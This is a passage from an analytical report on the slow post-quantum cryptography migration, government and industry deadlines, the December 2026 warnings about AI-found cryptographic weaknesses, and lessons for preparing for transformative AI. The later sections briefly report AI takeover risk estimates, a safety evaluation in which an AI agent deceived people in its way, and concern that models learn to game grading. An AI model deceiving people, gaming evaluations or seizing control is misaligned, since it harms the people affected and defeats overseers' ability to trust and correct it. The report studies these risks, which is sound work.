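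The group games exaggerate a hospital's reason to leave the work to others. A player who gave nothing was just as safe as one who gave everything, but a hospital that encrypts its own records with ML-KEM gets most of the benefit itself. However, much of the harm from a hospital's delay would fall on its patients, a problem the games understate because the students could all see the loss coming out of their own money.

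Where organisations depend on one another, changing the payoffs may work better than improving the forecast. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. They also mention technical standards that become more valuable to each user as others adopt them. A payment network could impose a similar restriction by refusing connections from banks that hadn't switched to post-quantum cryptography by a set date. Each bank would then know what it had to do and by when, even though Q-Day remained unknown.

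Together, the experiments support setting near dates for limited pieces of work rather than one distant date for everything. They also support penalties that grow with delay but still leave people a reason to finish after missing a date. They provide much less evidence about who should set the dates. Students with imposed deadlines completed slightly more lists than those who could set their own, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The students also couldn't change a date once they had chosen it, whereas a company that sets its own migration date can later move it.

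## Deadlines set by governments and companies, and the response so far

Several governments and companies have set administrative deadlines for the post-quantum migration. In May 2022, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 10, which set a 2035 target for US federal systems. Most of the later deadlines were set less than two years ago, and few carry a penalty. In December 2026, two AI companies announced a discovery, unrelated to progress on quantum computers, that gave organisations a new reason to hurry.

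### The dates for US government systems

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (Federal Register, 2026), which the White House website listed as 14409. The order requires agencies to move their high-value assets and high-impact systems to post-quantum key establishment by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. High-impact systems are those where a security failure could do severe harm.

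OMB had 90 days to turn the order into instructions and did so in two. In that memo, Vought added other systems that an agency considers especially vulnerable, including those whose data will still be sensitive in 2030. He divided the work into five phases:

| Phase | Years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026–2027 | Inventory, risk assessment and planning |
| 2 | 2027–2028 | Pilots and the first migrations |
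| 3 | 2028–2030 | Key establishment on priority systems |
| 4 | 2031 | Signatures on priority systems |
| 5 | By 2035 | All remaining systems |

The 2035 target therefore still applies to ordinary systems, though Vought allows for risk and for whether suitable products are on sale. Otto (2026) overstates the change in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writing that the order moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Vought's objective for the programme as a whole is "mitigating as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, so an agency that falls short could argue that the rest wasn't feasible.

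An earlier executive order also requires agencies to support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030. Hybrid key exchange on the web depends on TLS 1.3, so an agency that leaves the upgrade until the last day will have less than a year to finish the rest of the migration.

Agencies' migration plans were due on 22 October 2026, almost five months before CISA's deadline of 19 March 2027 for publishing the minimum contents of a cryptographic bill of materials. An agency that bought a discovery tool in time to write its plan might find that the tool omits something CISA wants. Vought expects agencies to continue revising their plans, which should reduce the problem.

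The order's effect on suppliers could matter more than its effect on agencies. The council that writes federal purchasing rules has until 19 December 2026 to propose that "covered contractors" comply with NIST's federal standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. As worded, that seems to include the signature standards, a year before agencies themselves have to use post-quantum signatures. The proposal wouldn't bind anyone until the council had consulted the public and issued a final rule. A company that couldn't comply would then risk losing federal sales, and many contractors sell the same products to banks and hospitals.

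The order also gives NIST until 19 December to revise its testing programme so that products are certified faster. NIST must start a pilot migration of some of its own systems by then and finish it by the end of 2027.

National security systems, which include classified and military networks, have separate deadlines. Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* lists the end of 2025 for certain systems, 2027 for new purchases, and 2035 for everything. The purchasing rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is probably the strictest of the American deadlines. It applies before the government has paid, so a supplier without post-quantum cryptography can lose the order, while an agency that misses a migration date still has a working system.

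### NIST's date for retiring the old methods

NIST published its own timetable on 27 October 2026 in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Cooper, 2026). It will disallow the old public-key methods under its standards after 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026). Before that, it will "deprecate" them, meaning organisations may keep using them but must accept the risk.

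The 2024 draft would have deprecated only shorter keys, such as 2048-bit RSA, after 2030. Ivezic (2026) reports in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that NIST's final version deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size. This makes sense because a somewhat larger quantum computer could also break longer keys with Shor's algorithm. It also prevents organisations from meeting the 2030 date by switching to longer RSA keys, which they would have to replace before 2035.

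NIST's dates bind federal agencies and anyone whose contract or regulator requires NIST-approved cryptography. They don't bind other businesses, though those businesses' software suppliers may follow them anyway. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, reports that NIST estimates earlier changes of cryptography took 10 to 20 years. A ten-year change starting when the standards were published in August 2024 would end in August 2034, more than three and a half years after the date for key establishment on priority systems. The government is therefore asking its agencies to do the hardest part of the work much faster than organisations usually have.

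### Dates elsewhere

In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to work out what they need to change and make a plan by 2028, move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2031, and finish by 2035. A few months later, EU member states agreed a roadmap under which every country should start by the end of 2026, protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030, and move as many other uses as feasible by 2035. Neither timetable is legally binding, and ordinary companies are not fined for ignoring them.

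Many other countries have published roadmaps or guidelines, though not always with a deadline. *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a list kept by the mobile phone industry's trade body, GSMA, includes roadmaps from India, a guideline from Japan, and a roadmap for Jordan's financial sector. Estonia was still developing its roadmap.

Czech guidance differs from the American order on signatures. According to GSMA, the Czech authorities recommend moving key establishment to post-quantum cryptography by 2030 or the early 2030s, but want post-quantum signatures on software and firmware as soon as possible. This suits devices such as a car or satellite that checks its updates with a fixed key for fifteen years. A single late date for all signatures, like the American one, gives manufacturers no reason to treat those devices as urgent.

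Otto reports that Google has set itself a 2029 deadline for adopting post-quantum cryptography. Nobody outside Google can enforce that deadline, but Google runs a browser, a cloud service and a large email service, so its schedule will determine when many other organisations get post-quantum connections.

These were the main dates at the end of November 2026, along with one for website certificates:

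| Set by | Applies to | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2022 | Federal systems | 2035 | A target |
| US president, 2026 | High-value and high-impact civilian systems | End of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures | Binding on agencies, with no stated penalty |
| US president, 2026 | Covered federal contractors | End of 2030 | Not binding until there is a final rule |
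| US national security policy | New purchases for national security systems | 1 January 2027 | Binding on buyers |
| NIST | Users of NIST-approved cryptography | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Binding where a law, contract or regulator requires NIST's standards |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | British organisations, especially large ones | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Advice |
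| EU member states | Member states and their organisations | End of 2026, 2030 and 2035 | An agreed recommendation |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 | Its own promise |
| CA/Browser Forum | Public website certificates | 47-day limit from 15 March 2029 | Browsers can reject certificates that break it |

Even the binding American dates are hard to enforce. The June order sets no penalty, and its last section says that nobody can use it to sue the government. A president can still put pressure on an agency's leaders, as OMB did during the Y2K repair when it demanded monthly reports from slow agencies. Those reports had more effect because everyone knew that the deadline of 1 January 2000 could not be moved. An agency that misses the end-of-2030 deadline can ask for another year, and its systems will keep working as before unless a CRQC exists by then.

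### A deadline that browsers can enforce

The deadlines for shortening certificate lifetimes are enforced almost automatically. The CA/Browser Forum, whose members issue certificates and make browsers, cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. The maximum will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029.

Every certificate has a start date and an end date, so a browser can calculate the certificate's lifetime and refuse to open the site if it is too long. Nobody has to inspect the website's owner or argue about whether compliance was feasible. Issuers also have a strong reason to comply, because browser makers can stop trusting their certificates altogether. In late 2024, Google stopped trusting new Entrust certificates in Chrome, citing the company's repeated failures to follow industry rules.

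Website owners therefore have little opportunity to put the change off. From March 2029 no compliant issuer will sell a certificate that lasts a year, and owners who renew by hand will have to do so about eight times a year. Anyone who forgets will have a broken website within seven weeks. Unlike the harm from "harvest now, decrypt later", the harm from this kind of delay comes quickly and falls on the organisation that delayed.

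Browser makers could in principle enforce post-quantum key exchange in a similar way, by refusing to connect to servers that don't support ML-KEM. But about half of the popular sites in Dubey and Varshney's scan lacked that support. A browser that blocked those sites would lose users to one that didn't, so the makers would have to agree on a date or wait until few unprotected sites were left. Shorter-lived certificates are also much easier to supply than post-quantum ones, because they need no new mathematics and every existing browser can already read them.

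Browsers also can't check most of what an organisation has to migrate, such as the connection between a hospital's database and its backups, or the key that signs updates for its scanners. A purchasing rule or an auditor would have to enforce requirements for those systems, as browsers do for certificates.

### Whether the dates have changed behaviour

Most of the available surveys were done too early to show the effect of the June order. Cambridge Consultants, ISACA, Entrust, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and DigiCert had all finished surveying by the end of May 2026. Loizou and Ghadafi scanned British websites on 30 June, eight days after Trump signed the order, but most of what they found was the work of hosting companies.

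In Axiad's July survey of American organisations, taken after both the order and the OMB memo, 30% of respondents named waiting for more guidance from regulators as an obstacle. Many of them may have been right. The order sets dates for federal agencies and will eventually set one for contractors, but American retailers and private hospitals still had no date of their own. Other respondents may have been using the regulators as an excuse. One survey taken after the order can't show whether the share had risen or fallen, and people who want guidance on how to migrate may not want a deadline.

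The older 2035 target seems to have achieved little by itself. By September 2025, more than three years after Biden set it, GAO had found that only one of 24 agencies fully met any of the three requirements it checked. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that national timetables bore little relation to what servers in each country supported. Both results fit the experiments in which people put off work with a distant deadline, but they have other explanations. Agencies had no final standards until August 2024, and servers get post-quantum support mainly from a few international companies that take little account of national dates.

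Agencies' October plans are the earliest countable response to the new dates. Even if every agency filed on time, that would be weak evidence of progress, because agencies have submitted inventories every year without migrating much. The pilots due in 2027 and 2028 will be a better test of progress.

Nobody has yet run a clean test of whether an administrative deadline speeds up the post-quantum migration. Researchers could measure the same mail servers, remote-access systems and software signatures before and after the order, both in the federal agencies it covers and in state governments, which are outside its scope. They would need to exclude any systems that an outside provider had upgraded for all its customers. The deadlines would be a likely cause if the federal systems improved much faster, while equal improvement in both groups would probably have another cause.

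That test is now harder to run. Since December 2026, state governments have had a new reason to hurry too.

### The warnings of 2 December

The week began on 30 November with Anthropic's theoretical attack on lattice problems, which the company had first shown to outside cryptographers and the US government. Otto reports that Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run.

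On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director explained that AI companies had told them about discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", a reason that had little to do with quantum hardware. The agencies added that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

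In its guidance, the NSA told organisations to list their public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that manage certificates, decide what to do about equipment that can't take updates, and move web services to TLS 1.3. It also listed cryptographic methods to find and remove, including some widely used by websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies.

Inclusion on that list does not mean an algorithm has been broken. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not say the methods had become weaker, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems. The NSA also suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change, but that was already the minimum in its older set of approved methods, so the suggestion reveals little about the discoveries.

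Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government that day in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, which urged organisations to speed up the migration "as soon as possible". The statement is two sentences long and contains no date. That was a missed opportunity, since these companies run much of the world's web hosting, cloud computing and email. They could have given their customers a real deadline by naming the day their own services would stop accepting the old key exchange.

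Some better-informed people made more alarming statements. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" that was "a big deal". He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was at risk, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

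Others urged calm. The experts in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to move quickly. British officials confirmed that the discovery existed and affected cryptography now in use, but saw "no immediate threat", according to a Register report that Tsai quotes. Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wanted organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, and recommended "a measured approach" for most others.

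On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, starting with high-risk systems. It also called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI tools for analysing cryptography are improving quickly.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI announced

The two companies gave more detail in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models in recent months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and are unrelated to Anthropic's attack on lattices.

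The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. A programmer can fix a mistake in a cryptographic library without changing the algorithm, but if the algorithm itself is weak, every correct implementation of it is weak too. Organisations may then have to replace the algorithm, which is the same slow job as the post-quantum migration.

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they used and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

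Outsiders therefore can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. An attack might take a week on rented computers, or it might be far beyond any existing computer and still count as a weakness. The statement also doesn't specify whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, writes that AI rather than quantum computers found the flaws, and that they probably affect the same older systems that post-quantum cryptography will replace. An attacker might still need a quantum computer to exploit flaws that AI found. The agencies listed the discoveries "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", so they at least regarded the discoveries as an additional danger.

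The secrecy is defensible, because publishing the methods would help attackers before most organisations could respond. Two governments have confirmed that the discoveries are real, so the evidence doesn't come only from companies that benefit from a reputation for powerful models. But nobody outside a small group can check the claim that there is no immediate threat.

### A danger that the hardware forecasts did not cover

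Almost all the forecasting behind the official dates is about when someone will build a CRQC. The expert surveys and hardware estimates weren't designed to predict a weakness that a researcher finds with an AI model, and couldn't have done so.

In Mosca's rule, z is the number of years until a CRQC exists. An insurer is concerned with the time until anyone can read its files by any means, which may be shorter than z and can't be longer. The survey's lower estimate is a 28% chance of a CRQC within ten years. If there were also an independent 10% chance of a practical mathematical attack in that time, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.72 × 0.90, or about 35%. The 10% is only an illustration, since nobody has published a figure for mathematical attacks based on comparable evidence.

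Most plans leave signatures until later because they expect that forging them will require a CRQC. The American date for signatures, a year after the one for key establishment, relies on the same expectation. A mathematical attack that runs on ordinary computers could also undermine this order. If one arrives in four years, a company whose login system needs five years to migrate should have started a year ago.

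A mathematical attack might also come without warning, because it can go from unknown to working without anyone building a visible machine. Security staff can follow the growth of quantum computers from published experiments, even if developers become more secretive near the end. Anthropic and OpenAI reached their findings separately in recent months, which suggests that other groups with similar models could do the same. The companies similarly wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

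The planned defence also works against this danger, partly by luck. Organisations were already preparing to abandon RSA and elliptic curves for another reason, and the replacements happen to use different mathematics. The next discovery could be in lattices, which would hurt the organisations that had migrated. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells software for managing certificates, told Otto that organisations can no longer "deploy once and leave in place" their cryptography. He has a product to sell, but the events of that week support him. A company with crypto-agile systems would be better prepared for either discovery than one that had only swapped RSA for ML-KEM.

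### How the two companies changed their own dates

Anthropic and OpenAI also brought their migrations forward, from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is the clearest case so far of organisations changing their schedule, and they did so because of evidence of a threat. Nearly half of respondents in the British survey had said that stronger evidence would prompt organisations to act.

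The companies have only announced a plan, and they may miss the new date. If they meet it, their earlier schedule must have included years that the work didn't need. That would suggest that other organisations' schedules also contain some slack, though probably less, because both companies are young and rich, have many programmers, and don't have to replace a 25-year-old mainframe or the controllers in a water plant. Hickman expects critical infrastructure to have the most trouble, because its operators may lack the money or staff to move as quickly as the threats change.

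Anthropic and OpenAI discovered the weaknesses and can judge how long they have, but most organisations can't. An insurer's head of security, for example, has read that the matter is urgent and that there is no immediate threat, and still can't tell the finance director in which year the loss would occur. None of the December statements gave private companies a date to finish by, so the insurer has no new deadline in 2027 unless its supervisor sets one.

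## What the case implies for preparing for transformative AI

Organisations put off post-quantum cryptography largely because Q-Day has no date. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, has no agreed date either. This suggests by analogy that governments and companies will put off preparing for it too, unless something other than a date makes preparing urgent.

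The best-known essays on preparing for AI without knowing when it will arrive use comparisons such as fires, volcanoes and the hole in the ozone layer. None of them mentions Y2K or post-quantum cryptography, so there is no standard version of the argument from those two cases to test.

### How well the argument holds up

The evidence only partly supports the claim that organisations have been slow to adopt post-quantum cryptography largely because they have no deadline. In the economic models, a missing date can keep a biased planner waiting forever, and people in British finance said the lack of dates made it harder to persuade their boards. But organisations also lacked final standards until August 2024, depended on suppliers, and could leave much of the harm to their customers. Many also started late on Y2K, even though everyone knew the date. It would be fairer to say "partly because",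 and nobody has measured how much the missing deadline contributes.

The claim that transformative AI has no agreed date is much safer, since the forecasts differ by decades.

Even if both claims were true, the conclusion would need qualifying, because several things other than a deadline have already sped up the move to post-quantum cryptography. Nearly half of popular websites got post-quantum key exchange because a few large providers switched it on. Anthropic and OpenAI cut years off their own schedules after finding weaknesses in existing cryptography.

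A missing date also doesn't affect everyone equally. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that governments, academics and civil society do too little to prepare for an early arrival of transformative AI. But he adds in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, that professionals already working on AI risk hedge strongly against it, perhaps too strongly. The analogy is therefore a better guide to how hospitals, schools and ministries will act than to how AI safety researchers will. For most organisations, preparing for transformative AI competes with work that has a due date, much as the insurer's post-quantum project does.

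### How far apart the forecasts are

Ord's essay collects several forecasts, and the table adds two that Paul Christiano gave in November 2026. Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (January 2025) | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
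| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
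| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence, if the industry doesn't slow down | About one in three within a year |
| Paul Christiano | An AI takeover | About 10% within a year |

These people are forecasting different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. A quantum computer either recovers a key or it doesn't, but transformative AI may not arrive at a clear moment. Ord compares this to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't tell at which step they entered it. A forecast year could pass and people could still disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived.

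The arrival date of transformative AI is also much more uncertain than Q-Day. The 80% range in *Quantum Horizon* covers about 28 years, while Ord's covers 97. In August 2026 Ord told the interviewer Wiblin that his median was still 2038, but that transformative AI was possible within nine months.

Christiano's warning is far more urgent. In a lecture in Toronto, he said that the danger of AI systems taking over within three years was high (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that an ordinary person or even a president would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen would be to stop the US military. In an interview a week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of a takeover next year at about 10%, and he thought it would be significantly higher if developers raced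 ahead without precautions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Other people's timelines are also getting shorter, though not always independently. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) had already begun to expect drastic change within months rather than years, and cites Christiano's interview as a further reason. Agreement between experts is weaker evidence when one has persuaded the other than when they reached their forecasts separately.

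In the same month, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) took a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They agree that AI is transformative, but expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress does. Two of them made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet.

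The slow post-quantum migration supports part of Kapoor and colleagues' view of how AI will change the world. Organisations that need a decade to replace their encryption are unlikely to rebuild themselves around AI in a year, which is reassuring if AI's effects depend on organisations adopting it. In Christiano's scenario, however, AI systems take control without a hospital or a ministry having to install them. The evidence is then worrying, because organisations would also be slow to defend themselves.

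### Waiting for an alarm

Someone without a date to prepare by might plan to wait for an unmistakable warning. Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that no such warning will come. "Artificial general intelligence" usually means AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people.

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody did anything, and a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is,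 but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving.

According to Yudkowsky, the warning signs for AI are "always going to be arguable". When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than they had thought. We can't rely on experts to warn us either. In 1901, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane, Wilbur Wright said powered flight was fifty years away.

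At one conference, a panel of prominent researchers agreed that human-level AI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. This suggests that some confident long-range forecasts are poorly supported, though a forecast about the next thirty years can be right even if the forecaster is vague about the next two.

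Yudkowsky also offers a test for procrastination, using an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose astronomers see an alien ship that will land in thirty years, and someone says it is too early to do anything. A person with a good reason to wait should be able to say what people ought to do and when, so one who can't is probably putting it off. Likewise, a bank that says it is waiting for cheaper firmware but can't say when it will start is probably procrastinating.

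Katja Grace, who studies forecasts of AI, doubts that people need an alarm at all. She argues in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that groups usually become concerned gradually. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another agrees, and a third goes to look. Concern about the ozone layer seems to have grown in roughly this way before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, after which several countries banned the chemicals responsible.

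Real fire alarms are also less effective than Yudkowsky's argument implies. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even with an alarm ringing. Grace thinks alarms often work because an authority decided in advance that everyone must leave. An official can write that rule away from any smoke and without looking frightened.

Grace's practical advice is to build alarms for AI. Researchers would choose measurable benchmarks in advance, get respected bodies to agree which precautions should follow when AI reaches each benchmark, and publicise how close it is. She suspects that if people rely on the gradual process alone, they will agree to act on AI too late.

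Events since then partly support each of them. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) reports that in September 2026 staff at an AI company posted publicly about possible human extinction, and major American newspapers ran opinion pieces calling for action. Butterick is a lawyer in several lawsuits against AI companies, but the public statements are easy to check. Voicing alarm has clearly become less embarrassing, as Grace would have expected.

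But people still disagree about what the signs mean, as Yudkowsky predicted. Archer and Suhendra (2026) titled their essay *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, though its subtitle adds that they still pose risks. Official warnings don't settle such disagreements either. When US agencies urged faster migration to post-quantum cryptography in December 2026, some experts treated the warning as an emergency and others called for calm.

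### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Another response to a missing date is to prepare for several dates at once. Ord compares the situation to that of a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't ignore the danger just because the volcano probably won't erupt.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a way to divide the effort. Work aimed at an early arrival is useful only if transformative AI arrives early, which may be unlikely. But if it does, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each extra contribution matters more.

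Cotton-Barratt assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, and that each doubling of the total work therefore adds about the same chance of solving it. If p is the probability of an arrival date and x is all the work that people will have done by then, the value of one extra unit of work aimed at that date is roughly proportional to

p ÷ x

Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2030 and an 80% chance of arriving in 2045. Without extra funding, researchers will have done 100 researcher-years of relevant safety work if it arrives in 2030, or 1,000 if it arrives in 2045. For simplicity, assume each project helps in only one of the two cases.

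An extra researcher-year is worth 0.20 ÷ 100, or 0.002, if it goes to the early case, and 0.80 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0008, if it goes to the late case. The early case is a quarter as likely, but an extra researcher-year on it is worth two and a half times as much. With these amounts of work, the extra researcher-year is worth more in the early case whenever that case's probability is above about 9%.

A funder should not necessarily put everything into the early case, because each further researcher-year adds less as that case's total grows. After 150 extra researcher-years, one more adds 0.20 ÷ 250 = 0.0008, the same as in the late case. A funder with 250 researcher-years to allocate should give 170 to the early case and 80 to the late one.

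The result can reverse if today's work attracts more people to the field. If one researcher-year spent now on training students produced five researcher-years by 2045, it would be worth 5 × 0.0008 = 0.004, twice as much as a year of work on the early case.

Cotton-Barratt found a similar reversal using estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford. In 2015 they thought AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that. They judged work on the early case 1.5 times as relevant, and expected the late case to receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these median estimates makes early-case work 3.3 times as valuable as late-case work. In a second model, where work attracts more work, it was 0.66 times as valuable. Each estimate came from five to eight people, and swapping one person's numbers for another's could change the answer. Cotton-Barratt concludes only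 that both kinds of work deserve attention, with a weak case for doing more on early arrival. A later model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also supports spending more now.

Long projects can still be worthwhile. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have any influence keeps about 80% of its expected value. In a 2014 essay, Ord recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction and building up the field. That decade is over, so by that reasoning more of the effort should now go into direct work on the problem.

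The formula doesn't suit a company replacing its encryption. Nobody else will migrate an insurer's systems, and the tenth system may be as valuable to protect as the first. The insurer's reason to start early is Mosca's rule, while the reason in AI safety is that the research might otherwise not be done in time.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Organisations replacing RSA can install a published standard such as ML-KEM, but AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, has no equivalent. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will help find a solution. A deadline can make a bank install ML-KEM sooner, but it can't ensure that researchers find an alignment method by 2030. A developer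 facing such a deadline might declare its existing method good enough.

Some preparation for AI resembles the post-quantum migration. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft. According to Constantin, Christiano estimates that fixing the security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. Engineers know how to do much of that work, so a deadline could help.

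Another difference is that many thousands of organisations have to change their cryptography, while a few companies and governments control the most advanced AI. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one, though he admits that few people share his view that developers should stop now. A small group can move quickly, as Cloudflare did for its customers, but only if its members want to. The resilience that Kapoor and colleagues call for would need action from far more organisations, so it is probably the part of AI preparation most likely to be delayed in the way cryptography has been.

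AI also gives more warning than quantum computing does. A quantum computer below the required size can't break a bank's encryption, whereas weaker AI systems already do useful work and sometimes cause harm. Field describes a safety evaluation in 2026 in which an AI agent deceived people who were in its way. Incidents like this could prompt organisations to act. But the most important systems may be ones the public hasn't seen. Christiano argues that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control.

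The greatest difference may be that AI developers bring transformative AI closer through their own work, whereas an insurer that delays its migration has no effect on when Q-Day arrives. AI developers also earn money and gain on their rivals by moving fast. The same companies do much of the work on making AI safe, so they may miss a safety deadline in order to launch a product.

Because developers influence the date, they could also postpone it. Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year assumes that the industry doesn't slow down. A government could therefore set a condition instead of a date, for example by requiring developers to pass a security test before they train a more capable model. Such a rule would work whether transformative AI was two years away or twenty. But it would be hard to enforce across borders, and Christiano warns that an adversary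 could steal a model and continue developing it while its owner paused.

### What a near date can cost

Warnings with a near date can damage the credibility of the people who give them. Ord points out that most people treat a named year as the moment when "they are allowed to start complaining". He expects such complaints in 2027 because of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote. When it came out, Kokotajlo's own median estimate was already later than 2027, but many news outlets reported that year as a firm prediction. Cotton-Barratt had already warned in 2015 that too much confident talk of AI arriving early could make it harder to get attention for a later arrival.

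A year without an AI takeover is weak evidence against a forecast like Christiano's. Suppose one person puts the risk of a takeover next year at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If none happens, someone who had considered them equally credible should favour the second by only about 52% to 48%. Even if the risk were 10% every year, there would be about a 73% chance of three years without a takeover. The public is unlikely to do this calculation, and critics of Y2K preparations were quick to treat an uneventful New Year as proof of waste.

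Expecting transformative AI early can also lead governments to choose measures that work badly if it arrives late. Ord's example is the American limits on exports of advanced chips to China. They may help if it comes soon, but by 2035 China will have had 13 years of added incentive to build its own chip industry. A company makes a smaller version of this mistake if it rushes to replace RSA with ML-KEM in a way that makes it hard to switch algorithms again.

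These are good reasons to keep the deadline for a piece of work separate from the forecast of the danger. Gidney's support for retiring the old cryptography from 2030 doesn't depend on a forecast, so he wouldn't be proved wrong if 2030 passed without a quantum attack. A rule that AI developers must secure their models by the end of 2027 would likewise not be a prediction of when transformative AI will arrive. It would still be worth having if transformative AI didn't arrive until 2060, because companies and governments want to prevent theft anyway.

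### Practices that could carry over

Interim dates are most promising for work that people already know how to do and that outsiders can check. The experiments give little reason to think milestones alone will help much. The limit on certificate lifetimes is a better model, because browsers can enforce it. AI has few enforceable limits like this so far, though a cloud provider could refuse to run a large training job for a developer that hadn't passed a security audit.

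Y2K offers some evidence that public scorekeeping works, although money and the approaching deadline probably account for much of the progress, and agencies found ways to make their figures look better than they were. Field reports a concern that AI systems learn to game the grading because training rewards them for high scores. A published safety score could then mislead both because companies choose the easiest tests and because their models learn to look good on them. Independent testers and a fixed list of requirements would do more to stop companies choosing easy tests than to stop models gaming them.

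Mapping dependencies means finding out which services would fail if an AI system stopped working or someone misused it. A hospital might discover that its appointments, lab reports and emergency phone line all depend on the same AI supplier. Organisation A's cryptographic inventory, which narrowed the most urgent work to 12 services, is the best evidence that a map can help set priorities. There is much less evidence, from Organisation A or from US agencies, that mapping leads to action.

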